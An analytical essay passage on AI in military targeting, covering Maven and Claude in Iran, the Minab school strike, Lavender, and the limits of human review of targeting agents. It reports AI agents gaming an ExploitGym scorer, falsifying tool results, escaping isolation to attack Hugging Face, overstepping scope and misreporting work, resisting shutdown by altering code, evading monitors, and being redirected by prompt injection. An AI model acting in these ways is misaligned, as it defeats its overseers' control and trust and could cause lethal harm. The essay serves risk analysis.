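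These figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The data may no longer describe the current system. The formula also requires a false-alarm rate, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy alone.

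If a second sensor with the same error rates checks all 194 nominations, about 90 correct ones and one false one remain. Nearly 99% of the list is then correct, but five more real targets are missed. This works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If both checks rely on the same old map, the same wrong building will pass both. An agent that looks for confirmation can make things worse, since it may return three documents whose information was all copied from one source.

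### What is known about Claude in Iran

In March 2026, the Washington Post reported that the US military had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran with the help of Maven, a system that contained Anthropic's Claude. Three people familiar with the system said Maven was helping to provide and prioritise targets in real time, according to the opening of the report as carried in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two of them said most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day.

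The most specific claim is that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets during planning, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It comes from two of the Post's sources, in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

Later reports claimed more than the March passage supports. In September, the news agency IANS summarised the Post's earlier reporting as saying that the military had used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000. The March passage gives 1,000 as the number of targets struck and "hundreds" as the number suggested, and it credits the suggestions to Maven and Claude together. The phrase "helped identify" could describe either finding a launcher in raw intelligence or tidying up a list of known bases.

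Officials have publicly confirmed some of this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video briefing on March 11 that AI tools were helping his forces sift through large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. A day later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven combines data, matches targets with units and suggests courses of action. Neither man mentioned Claude in the remarks that Klare quotes.

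Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed in March that his company's products "are integrated with Anthropic". CSIS concludes that Anthropic's models had provided all of Maven's language-model functions until then. So there is good evidence that Claude was part of Maven, but weaker evidence, from a handful of unnamed people, that the two together proposed targets in Iran. There is no public information about what Claude contributed to any one nomination. In March, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model, which the government had just banned after a dispute over limits on its use.

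The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that is accurate, the software that proposes a target also performs part of the legal check, and the proposal and the check could both be based on the same incorrect record.

### The school in Minab

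On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some reports put the death toll above 170. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, for which more than two dozen current and former US officials spoke anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it.

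The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as military. Satellite pictures showed that it was a school. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. A picture from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

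The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because an image that old would date from about 2019, after the pitch had appeared.

The wrong label then went into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed it, but they all relied on the same wrong label. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. The reviewers were also short of time, because planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

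A different kind of specialist might have asked who lived, worked or studied at the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a 2022 Pentagon programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed Minab, and the rules did not require them to.

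Early accounts played down the role of AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from unnamed sources. Officials later told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. These accounts are compatible, since some people failed to update the database and others may have trusted the software to detect the problem.

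Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

Investigators have not publicly established that AI played any role in the strike. Anonymous officials describe overreliance on Maven, but the published accounts do not show that an AI system mistook the school for a base or that Claude handled the site's file. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the internal investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still going on. The Pentagon had still not given a cause by November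 22, according to a Russian news summary that drew on The Atlantic.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. This legal finding does not depend on the software. The White House dismissed the mission's report, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it is not binding.

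Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the Minab strike with two earlier American errors in Afghanistan: a 2015 attack on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 attack on misidentified individuals that killed ten civilians. Crootof argues that blaming AI for Minab could distract from long-standing problems at the Pentagon. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify such failures even when it did not create them. Minab fits both arguments, because the outdated record was dangerous even without AI, and a system that prepares hundreds of targets at once leaves less time to find it.

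### How a proposal shapes the decision

Software that only nominates targets can still strongly affect who is attacked. If a staff has time to examine only 50 of the 194 vehicles in the earlier example, the ranking determines which 50. A commander may reject half of those and never learn that a better target was ranked 120th, or that the system had left a vehicle off the list.

The system also selects the evidence that human reviewers see. A lawyer who receives a file headed "naval facility", with coordinates and a recommended missile, begins with the building already labelled as a target, unlike a lawyer who receives a picture of an unidentified building. Davidovic concludes that final human approval counts for little when an agent has chosen the facts behind it.

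If the agent also directs the sensors, its early guesses affect what it learns. An agent that suspects one village sends more drones there and finds more suspicious vehicles, partly because it looked harder. Another village may have just as many but appear quiet because fewer drones searched it. Unless the system records where it searched and found nothing, the agent's search choices can look like a pattern in the enemy's behaviour.

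### Could faster fusion protect civilians?

The information that might have saved the school already existed in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the two central failures at Minab were that the analyst's note was missed and that systems did not exchange data. Fusion software is meant to connect such systems. An agent that can read free-text remarks could, in principle, have found the note and flagged that it conflicted with the database.

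Several targeting experts told Bloomberg in June, in an article that NDTV carried, that they hoped more automation could help, for example by checking each proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. The Pentagon, in its revised targeting doctrine, also expects AI to corroborate data by comparing several platforms. After the Minab school strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. It has found some anomalies, according to a person quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. That is encouraging, but the source is anonymous, and the article does not give the number of anomalies that were real errors or the number of errors the function missed.

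Faster fusion could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software gathered the data, analysts could spend hours on the most important questions, including who else is near the target.

Whether they get those hours depends on what commanders do with the time saved. In Iran, commanders used much of the speed to strike more targets. CSIS describes 1,000 in a day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Suppose that better fusion cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1%, while the number of strikes rises from 100 to 1,000. Mistaken strikes then rise from 2 to 10, even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. If commanders kept the number of strikes at 100, mistaken strikes would fall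 to 1. The case for faster fusion is therefore strongest when armed forces use part of the time saved to verify targets and give someone the authority to remove targets from the list.

### The Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, four months after Minab, the Pentagon announced that it would build a network of AI agents for planning and targeting. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The shared network is meant to save individual units from building their own tools. Early uses include "predictive targeting", which could mean anything from forecasting where a launcher will drive next to proposing a building because it resembles earlier targets.

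Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. They are much closer to Davidovic's agent than to a fixed pipeline, because they would look for targets without waiting for an analyst's question. Stanley said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", and the department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Tucker (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

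A promise of human judgment does not specify how much of the evidence a commander will see. An agent could present an option with the conflicting reports, the age of the satellite image and the names of databases it could not reach. Or it could present only a name, a location and a recommended weapon, which a busy commander can approve much faster.

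## How an agent's actions can depart from what its commander meant

A commander who approves an agent's proposal still depends on how the agent carries it out. The agent has to turn a few words into dozens of smaller decisions, some of which the commander might have refused. An agent that does this badly while controlling an armed drone could kill someone, whereas an office assistant's mistakes usually result in a wrong booking or a deleted file. Several features of war also make an armed drone's mistakes harder to tolerate than those of other software.

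### Why lethal errors are different

Nobody can undo a strike. Software companies usually improve a product by releasing it, watching it fail and correcting it, but if the product selects targets, people may die before the correction. This does not by itself count against machines, because a shell fired by a human gun crew is just as final. Holding fire can be irreversible too, since a rocket launcher that survives may fire on a town an hour later. But it is a good reason to wait when waiting carries little risk, such as when a drone can circle for another ten minutes while someone checks a doubtful target, unless the target is about to fire or the battery is nearly empty.

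People often have little time to correct an agent's actions. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was not permitted to use the internet during a training run got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 13.5 kilometres in the 15 minutes before the alarm.

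A military watch officer would presumably react faster than the laboratory did, and some tasks are less urgent. If an agent only nominates a target for tomorrow, the staff has a day to find the mistake. The argument that people have too little time to catch errors is therefore strong for agents that direct weapons in flight and weaker for those that prepare target lists. However, the planners who approved the strike on the Minab school had days and still missed the error.

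An opponent also searches for errors. If a system misjudges one scene in a thousand, random testing will show an error rate of only 0.1%, but an enemy who finds that scene can stage it every day. Finding it takes effort. Armies fooled human gunners with dummy tanks long before AI, but an enemy can now capture one drone, experiment on it, and learn something about every other drone that runs the same software. Ukrainian investigators learned a Molniya's target list from a single wreck.

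### Two hundred drones with one fault

Running the same software on many weapons can also make their errors coincide. In a raid by 200 drones that each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object, an average of two will do so. If the errors are independent, about 13% of raids will have no errors, and fewer than one in 10,000 will have ten or more. If all the errors come from a single fault in the shared model, the average is still two, but 99% of raids will have no errors, and in the other 1% all 200 drones will attack the wrong object.

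Testing can easily miss such a fault. Suppose low sun on wet snow triggers it, and these conditions occur on 1% of days. Flying all 200 drones on one day then counts as only one trial, and there is an 82% chance that the conditions never occur in 20 test days.

Real systems will fall between these extremes, because drones see different scenes and language models choose their words with some randomness. There is some evidence that many agents can go wrong together from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that more than 90% of the 533 agents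 already active on an unauthorised message board quickly joined the attack. The agents were exchanging messages and recruiting one another, so this figure doesn't cleanly measure shared error, although drones in a swarm also exchange messages.

People in an organisation can also share errors, as the reviewers of the Minab file did when they all relied on the same wrong label. But once somebody finds a fault that all the drones share, a single update can remove it from every one. Until then, a commander can limit the damage by sending ten drones and checking what they hit before sending the other 190, though this gives up the surprise of a mass attack. A model from a second developer could check the first, but two models that learned from similar pictures may make the same mistakes.

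### The tanks that scattered

An order can go wrong even if every sensor works, because no order covers everything that may happen. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, suppose the order was "destroy the tank formation at the crossroads". If the tanks can average 30 kilometres per hour across country, then 20 minutes after scattering each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of the crossroads, an area of 314 square kilometres. If the agent controlling the swarm then finds three tanks in a wood, it could interpret its order in at least four ways.

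| Possible meaning of the order | What the agent does about the three tanks | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the vehicles that stood at the crossroads | Attacks only those that a sensor has followed since | The sensor may have confused two vehicles on the way |
| Destroy enemy tanks in the area | Attacks all three | They may stand beside a farmhouse that nobody has assessed, or their crews may be surrendering |
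| Stop the armoured advance | Attacks if they could still join it, and perhaps attacks their fuel trucks too | The list of targets grows beyond tanks |
| Destroy the formation while it is a formation | Holds fire and asks | The tanks escape and regroup |

The commander may have meant one of these things, or may never have thought about it. According to Just Security, hunting the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation as a target. If the swarm then violated the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

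Davidovic expects language-model agents to make such reinterpretations routinely, because they work by splitting a goal into smaller ones. In her example, an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might set separate goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. When a new aircraft appears on the radar, it might change their order of priority without needing anyone's approval. A written rule that the agent must consult a person when circumstances change helps only partly, because the model also has to interpret the rule, for instance by deciding whether three tanks in a wood count as a change.

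A better order would include the conditions that end it. The commander could limit it to vehicles that a sensor has tracked continuously since the approval, inside a marked area and until 14:40. The order could also tell the agent to circle and ask if it finds anything else. Ordinary code can enforce the time and area limits, but deciding whether this is the same tank still depends on sensors and a model's judgment.

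The enemy can exploit this caution by scattering, and a swarm that has lost its radio link cannot check with its commander. A commander might therefore prefer to write "any tank in this area until 14:40". That removes most of the ambiguity, but it replaces a particular formation with a general class of target. Under the Pentagon's 2023 definitions, the swarm would then no longer be semi-autonomous.

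### Surrender, injury and proportionality

Some instructions stay vague however carefully the commander words them. The law protects a tank crew that climbs out and surrenders, for example, but people surrender in many ways. They may raise their hands, wave a white shirt, or drop their rifles and sit down. An engineer can write a rule for raised arms but not one that reliably detects intent, and a man with raised arms may be signalling to a comrade. A badly wounded soldier can also look much like a sniper lying still when seen from the air, and the legal difference between them is whether they are still able and willing to fight.

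Proportionality is also difficult to program. A programmer would want numbers for the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage, and a rule for how much harm a given advantage justifies, but the law does not provide that rule. Analysts can roughly estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a launcher that threatens tomorrow's river crossing, for example, is worth more than destroying one that has almost run out of rockets.

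A language model has an advantage over a classifier in recognising surrender, because it may connect a white shirt on a stick with surrender even if nobody listed white shirts as a signal. But a model that explains the rule on surrender perfectly may still miss a surrender when a moving camera films it through smoke, and it may give a different answer when run again on the same footage.

Armed forces can reduce the problem by choosing missions that rarely raise these questions, such as attacks on radars over open sea. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly would have a similar effect on land, though it would still allow attacks on tanks, which have people inside. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist and probably the best-known advocate of lethal robots that comply with the law, also wants narrow missions.

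In *Counterpoint*, Arkin would confine these robots to missions with "bounded morality", where they have to follow moral standards only in the situations their designers planned for. He mentions clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone. Room clearing is an odd choice, because a house that soldiers have just stormed is one of the most likely places to find civilians and people who are wounded or surrendering.

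### Unfamiliar conditions

A model learns from the pictures and reports that its developers had, but the battlefield keeps changing. Engineers call the mismatch between the training data and current conditions distribution shift. Tank crews in Ukraine, for example, have welded cages and sheet metal onto their vehicles, and some now look like sheds. A model trained on ordinary tanks may miss them. If its developers then add pictures of the improvised armour, it may start to mistake real sheds for tanks. Weather can also cause such errors, as it did in the Pentagon's data on Maven.

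An agent with a memory can also start to behave differently without any change in its software. Davidovic imagines an agent that rates an area as a low threat. Six hours later it receives new radar data, finds that a similar pattern preceded an ambush in an earlier engagement, and raises the rating. Two copies of an agent can treat the same van differently because they have different histories. An officer who sees only the van can't easily tell whether one copy had more information or made a mistake.

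Developers can test a model in the season, terrain and weather where an armed force will use it. They can also add a program that detects pictures unlike those in the training data and makes the drone hold fire. The program works best on obvious differences such as fog. A tank that resembles a shed is harder for it to flag, because the picture may look like one of a normal shed. An armed force can also erase the agent's memory between missions and keep the threshold for an attack in code that the agent cannot alter. Both measures remove some of the adaptability that made the agent attractive.

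### A high score and a failed mission

Developers train and judge agents by measurements, and an agent may find ways to score better that do not serve the measurement's purpose. The Hugging Face attack began this way, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given these tasks began looking for ways to pass anyway.

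Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without completing the tasks. But their reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents spent days on schemes to get past the check they expected, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to find solutions to the tasks.

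A military agent could depart from its commander's intent without hacking anything. Suppose a commander orders an agent to find and destroy a launcher in a wood, and there is no launcher. If the agent's training rewarded confirmed hits and gave nothing for an honest report of failure, it might strike a burnt-out lorry of about the right length instead. People respond to such incentives too. American officers in Vietnam had a reason to inflate enemy body counts, because their superiors judged them by those counts.

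Training should reward an agent for answering "there is no launcher here" when that is true. A separate system or person should assess the damage after an attack, and the agent should not be able to edit the records that others use to judge it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the ExploitGym investigation contained tool results that agents had falsified. The cases the investigators noticed were small tests, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But falsified records would mislead people investigating a wrongful strike even if the agent had meant them only for a scorer.

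### Beyond the authorised scope

An agent can also pursue the right goal but use methods, enter places or attack targets that nobody permitted. OpenAI had intended its ExploitGym agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined because the results would be useful and their peers had asked for help.

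The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and analysed the transcripts with heavy use of AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Greenblatt says GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its commercial products at the time would have prevented the incident.

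Later results are mixed. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and reported the result. But Mint reported that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

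On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. In the company's own tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

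The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up early. Jain thinks it is hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Armed forces will face the same problem, because they want a drone to keep going when it loses its radio link. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then the company had resumed training its most capable models, but without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

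The percentages in these tests cannot be applied to weapons. In July, the agents' assigned task was already to break into software. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they had days, powerful tools and hundreds of other agents to work with. A drone agent that can only fly forward, turn, think or declare arrival has far fewer ways to exceed its orders. In weapons too, however, an agent's ability to state its limits is poor evidence that it will stay within them, especially when those limits get in the way of its goal.

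Suppose an agent has permission to watch a bridge with two unarmed drones. The van it is following drives away, the drones' batteries run low, and an armed drone from a neighbouring unit is close enough to take over. The armed force can keep the agent from using that drone by withholding its access codes, and can require a separate authorisation that the agent cannot issue before the drone releases a weapon. But the July agents found working access codes that someone had left exposed on the internet, and the September agent found a gap in a network that OpenAI had tried to close. Someone therefore has to test the barriers against an agent that is looking for a way through.

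### Failing to stop

A commander who notices a mistake will try to call the drones back, but some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog, controlled by a language model, that patrolled a room containing a shutdown button. When the model detected a person pressing the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown-related code.

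The agent interfered with its shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In simulation, an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made interference less common but did not eliminate it.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that models differed widely in how often they resisted shutdown, with some interfering with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message. This matters for armed forces because a rule that applies to every mission would naturally go in the system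 prompt.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Palisade's engineers suspect that the models are trying to finish the assigned task rather than to survive, ScienceAlert reported. Researchers at Google DeepMind responded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation, according to a short replication project from a BlueDot programme, published on BlueDot's blog. If they are right, clearer wording would be a simple remedy. The 97% figure suggests that clearer wording would not be enough for some models, although even an explicit ban on interference may leave a model with two instructions without telling it which comes first.

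If a school bus stops beside a launcher while a drone is approaching, its passengers would be in the same danger whatever caused the drone to continue its attack. In the robot experiment, the model could change the code that was supposed to stop it. Engineers can avoid this by sending the stop command directly to the autopilot or the fuze, through hardware and code that the model cannot alter. But the command won't arrive if the radio link is down. If the designers have made the drone abort whenever it loses the link, the enemy can protect the launcher with a jammer.

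### Deceptive inputs

The enemy can also cause an agent's mistakes deliberately. A language model receives its orders and its evidence through the same input, and it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a document and the model follows it as an instruction. On a battlefield, the text might be in a forged report or on a sign that a drone's camera can read. Much older methods, such as decoys and false radio messages, can deceive models as well as people. The enemy might want the drones to ignore a real column, or to hit civilians and disgrace the army that sent the drones.

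OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But it was harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. An army's staff might therefore have more trouble checking such a model, even if an enemy would find it harder to deceive.

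No known method removes the problem completely, but designers can limit what a deception achieves. They can let outside text influence where the agent looks but allow only a verified message from the chain of command to change what it may attack. They can also require a different type of sensor to confirm the target. A plywood tank that fools an ordinary camera will probably not fool a thermal camera unless it contains a heater.

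### Could a machine obey the law better than a frightened soldier?

Human soldiers also misread orders, panic, take revenge and shoot at people who are trying to surrender. Arkin thinks robots might eventually do better. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has clearly identified its target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It can carry sensors that no soldier has, and it does not feel fear or anger. Arkin calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but he also writes that he does not favour lethal autonomous weapons as such and hopes nobody will ever need them.

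Arkin (2016) writes in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* that there could be a moral imperative to use such robots if they did reduce civilian deaths. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided weapons in cities. He also warns that hasty deployment could lead to "dystopian futures".

The argument is weaker for drones than it seems, because a frightened soldier is often the wrong comparison. A pilot in a bunker ten kilometres away can also wait, watch and accept the loss of the aircraft, so remote control already provides much of the benefit Arkin describes wherever the radio link works. Where jamming has cut the link, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be no attack at all, or it may be an artillery barrage, in which case the drone could well be safer for civilians.

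A machine that feels no fear can still disobey. The model controlling Palisade's robot dog sometimes acted to keep the robot running, even though the robot had no life to lose. Some of OpenAI's agents pressured others to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. Arkin's reasons apply better to a robot with carefully designed rules than to a language model, which learned from human writing and from rewards for finishing tasks.

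The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare, but that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it is less useful for comparing machines with soldiers, since people still made most of the decisions in those wars. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a summary of Arkin's essay, Vaske concludes that it remains to be seen whether robots can follow the law as well as human soldiers. To find out, researchers would have to compare agents with soldiers and remote pilots in the same situations, and record how often each group made wrongful attacks and how many happened at once. The number at once matters because a machine that errs half as often as soldiers could still be the worse choice if hundreds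 of copies make the same error together.

Some critics would object even to autonomous weapons that outperformed humans. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. But he believes that the principle of distinction rests on respect for the people in a war, and that a weapon that selects its own targets violates this respect. He admits that this view has weaker foundations than some critics have claimed, but thinks they are strong enough to support a ban.

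*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a standard that a machine could in principle meet, which is to act as a responsible combatant would. The machine must attack only when militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from others, not target non-combatants, and minimize incidental harm to them. The paper leaves open whether any machine can do this.

Sparrow has also argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a robot's unlawful killing, because its programmers and commander could not control its choice and a machine cannot meaningfully be punished. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of such weapons and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. Responsibility remains a practical question in the case of the scattered tanks, because the commander approved a formation, the developers trained a general-purpose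 model, and neither chose the three tanks in the wood.

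## What a human supervisor can and cannot correct

Armed forces usually respond to worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will approve each attack, or at least watch it. This supervision helps only if the person can notice a mistake and prevent the strike. To do that, the person needs relevant information, enough time, some understanding of the system, the authority to refuse, and a working way to stop the weapon.

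Suppose an agent proposes a strike on a warehouse that an enemy unit used last year but where families now live. An officer reviews the proposal. The table lists five versions of what happens next.

| Missing condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Relevant information | The file contains only last year's picture, and the officer sees nothing wrong |
| Enough time | A new picture with washing lines is on page nine, and the officer has one minute |
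| Understanding of the system | The officer takes a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the enemy is inside, but it only measures how closely the building matches the one in the records |
| Authority to refuse | The officer has doubts, but a refusal needs a colonel's signature and an approval does not |
| Means of stopping | The officer sees children after the launch, but the drone has lost its radio link |

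In all five versions, the records would show that a human approved the strike. The conditions also affect one another. For example, more information takes longer to read, but an officer who knows where the system usually fails can check those points first.

### What reaches the officer, and for how long

At Minab, every reviewer relied on the same wrong label, so adding more reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a related problem, in which software determines which options reach a commander. Reports can also omit the source of intelligence. According to NZ Herald, those given to Israel's senior leaders did not indicate, for example, whether human analysts had produced it. A general who does not know that a claim came from a model has no reason to ask what errors that model tends to make.

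The war in Iran gives a rough idea of how much time reviewers have for each target. If 1,000 nominations arrive in 24 hours, one reviewer working without a break has 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers working in parallel have about 14 minutes for each, or less than four minutes per review if four specialists must check every file. These figures are illustrative, because the actual staffing is not public and planners had started reviewing targets days before the first strikes.

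Fourteen minutes may be plenty for a radar that several sensors detected this morning on a bare hilltop, but it is very little time to find out who uses a building in a town. The ten reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 900 simple cases and 99 minutes on each of the other 100, but somebody would first have to recognise the difficult cases. The Minab school would probably have been treated as a simple case, because confidence in its military classification was high.

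The Cove, a professional-development site for the Australian Army, describes a fictional night shift with a time limit close to the 86 seconds. A recommendation from an ally's model arrives at 02:47, and the officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The legal adviser has 30 seconds. The officer has never met anyone in the allied intelligence cell that spent 16 hours assembling the evidence.

Software could adjust the number of cases it sends to a person. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) proposes to do this using measurements of how often people miss threats or raise false alarms at each level of workload. The measurements came from only 18 participants with usable data in a simulated combat control system, so an armed force would have to repeat them with its own staff.

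### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known claim that officers approved targets almost without review concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. The claim's main source is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 that relied on unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point its list contained as many as 37,000 people.

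One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). At that speed, one person could get through a list of 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers also said the army knew that the Lavender system was only 90% accurate at identifying militants. If this meant that one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman mistaken for a militant, but not a male civil defence worker. Fortune reports that the system's data included some civil defence workers.

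Lavender only nominated people as targets, so officers were in the loop throughout. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a later analysis in +972 Magazine, stresses that these systems are not fully autonomous weapons.

The Conversation reported the army's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" and verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also cited an Israeli intelligence official who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Fortune could not verify the +972 account. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

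The army's reply and the +972 account could both be true, because the reply describes a rule that some officers may have ignored. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was setting the minimum score. Commanders set it for thousands of people at once, and an officer who later opened a single file could do little to correct it.

### Too much trust, or too little

Lavender's critics describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, and both errors have contributed to deaths.

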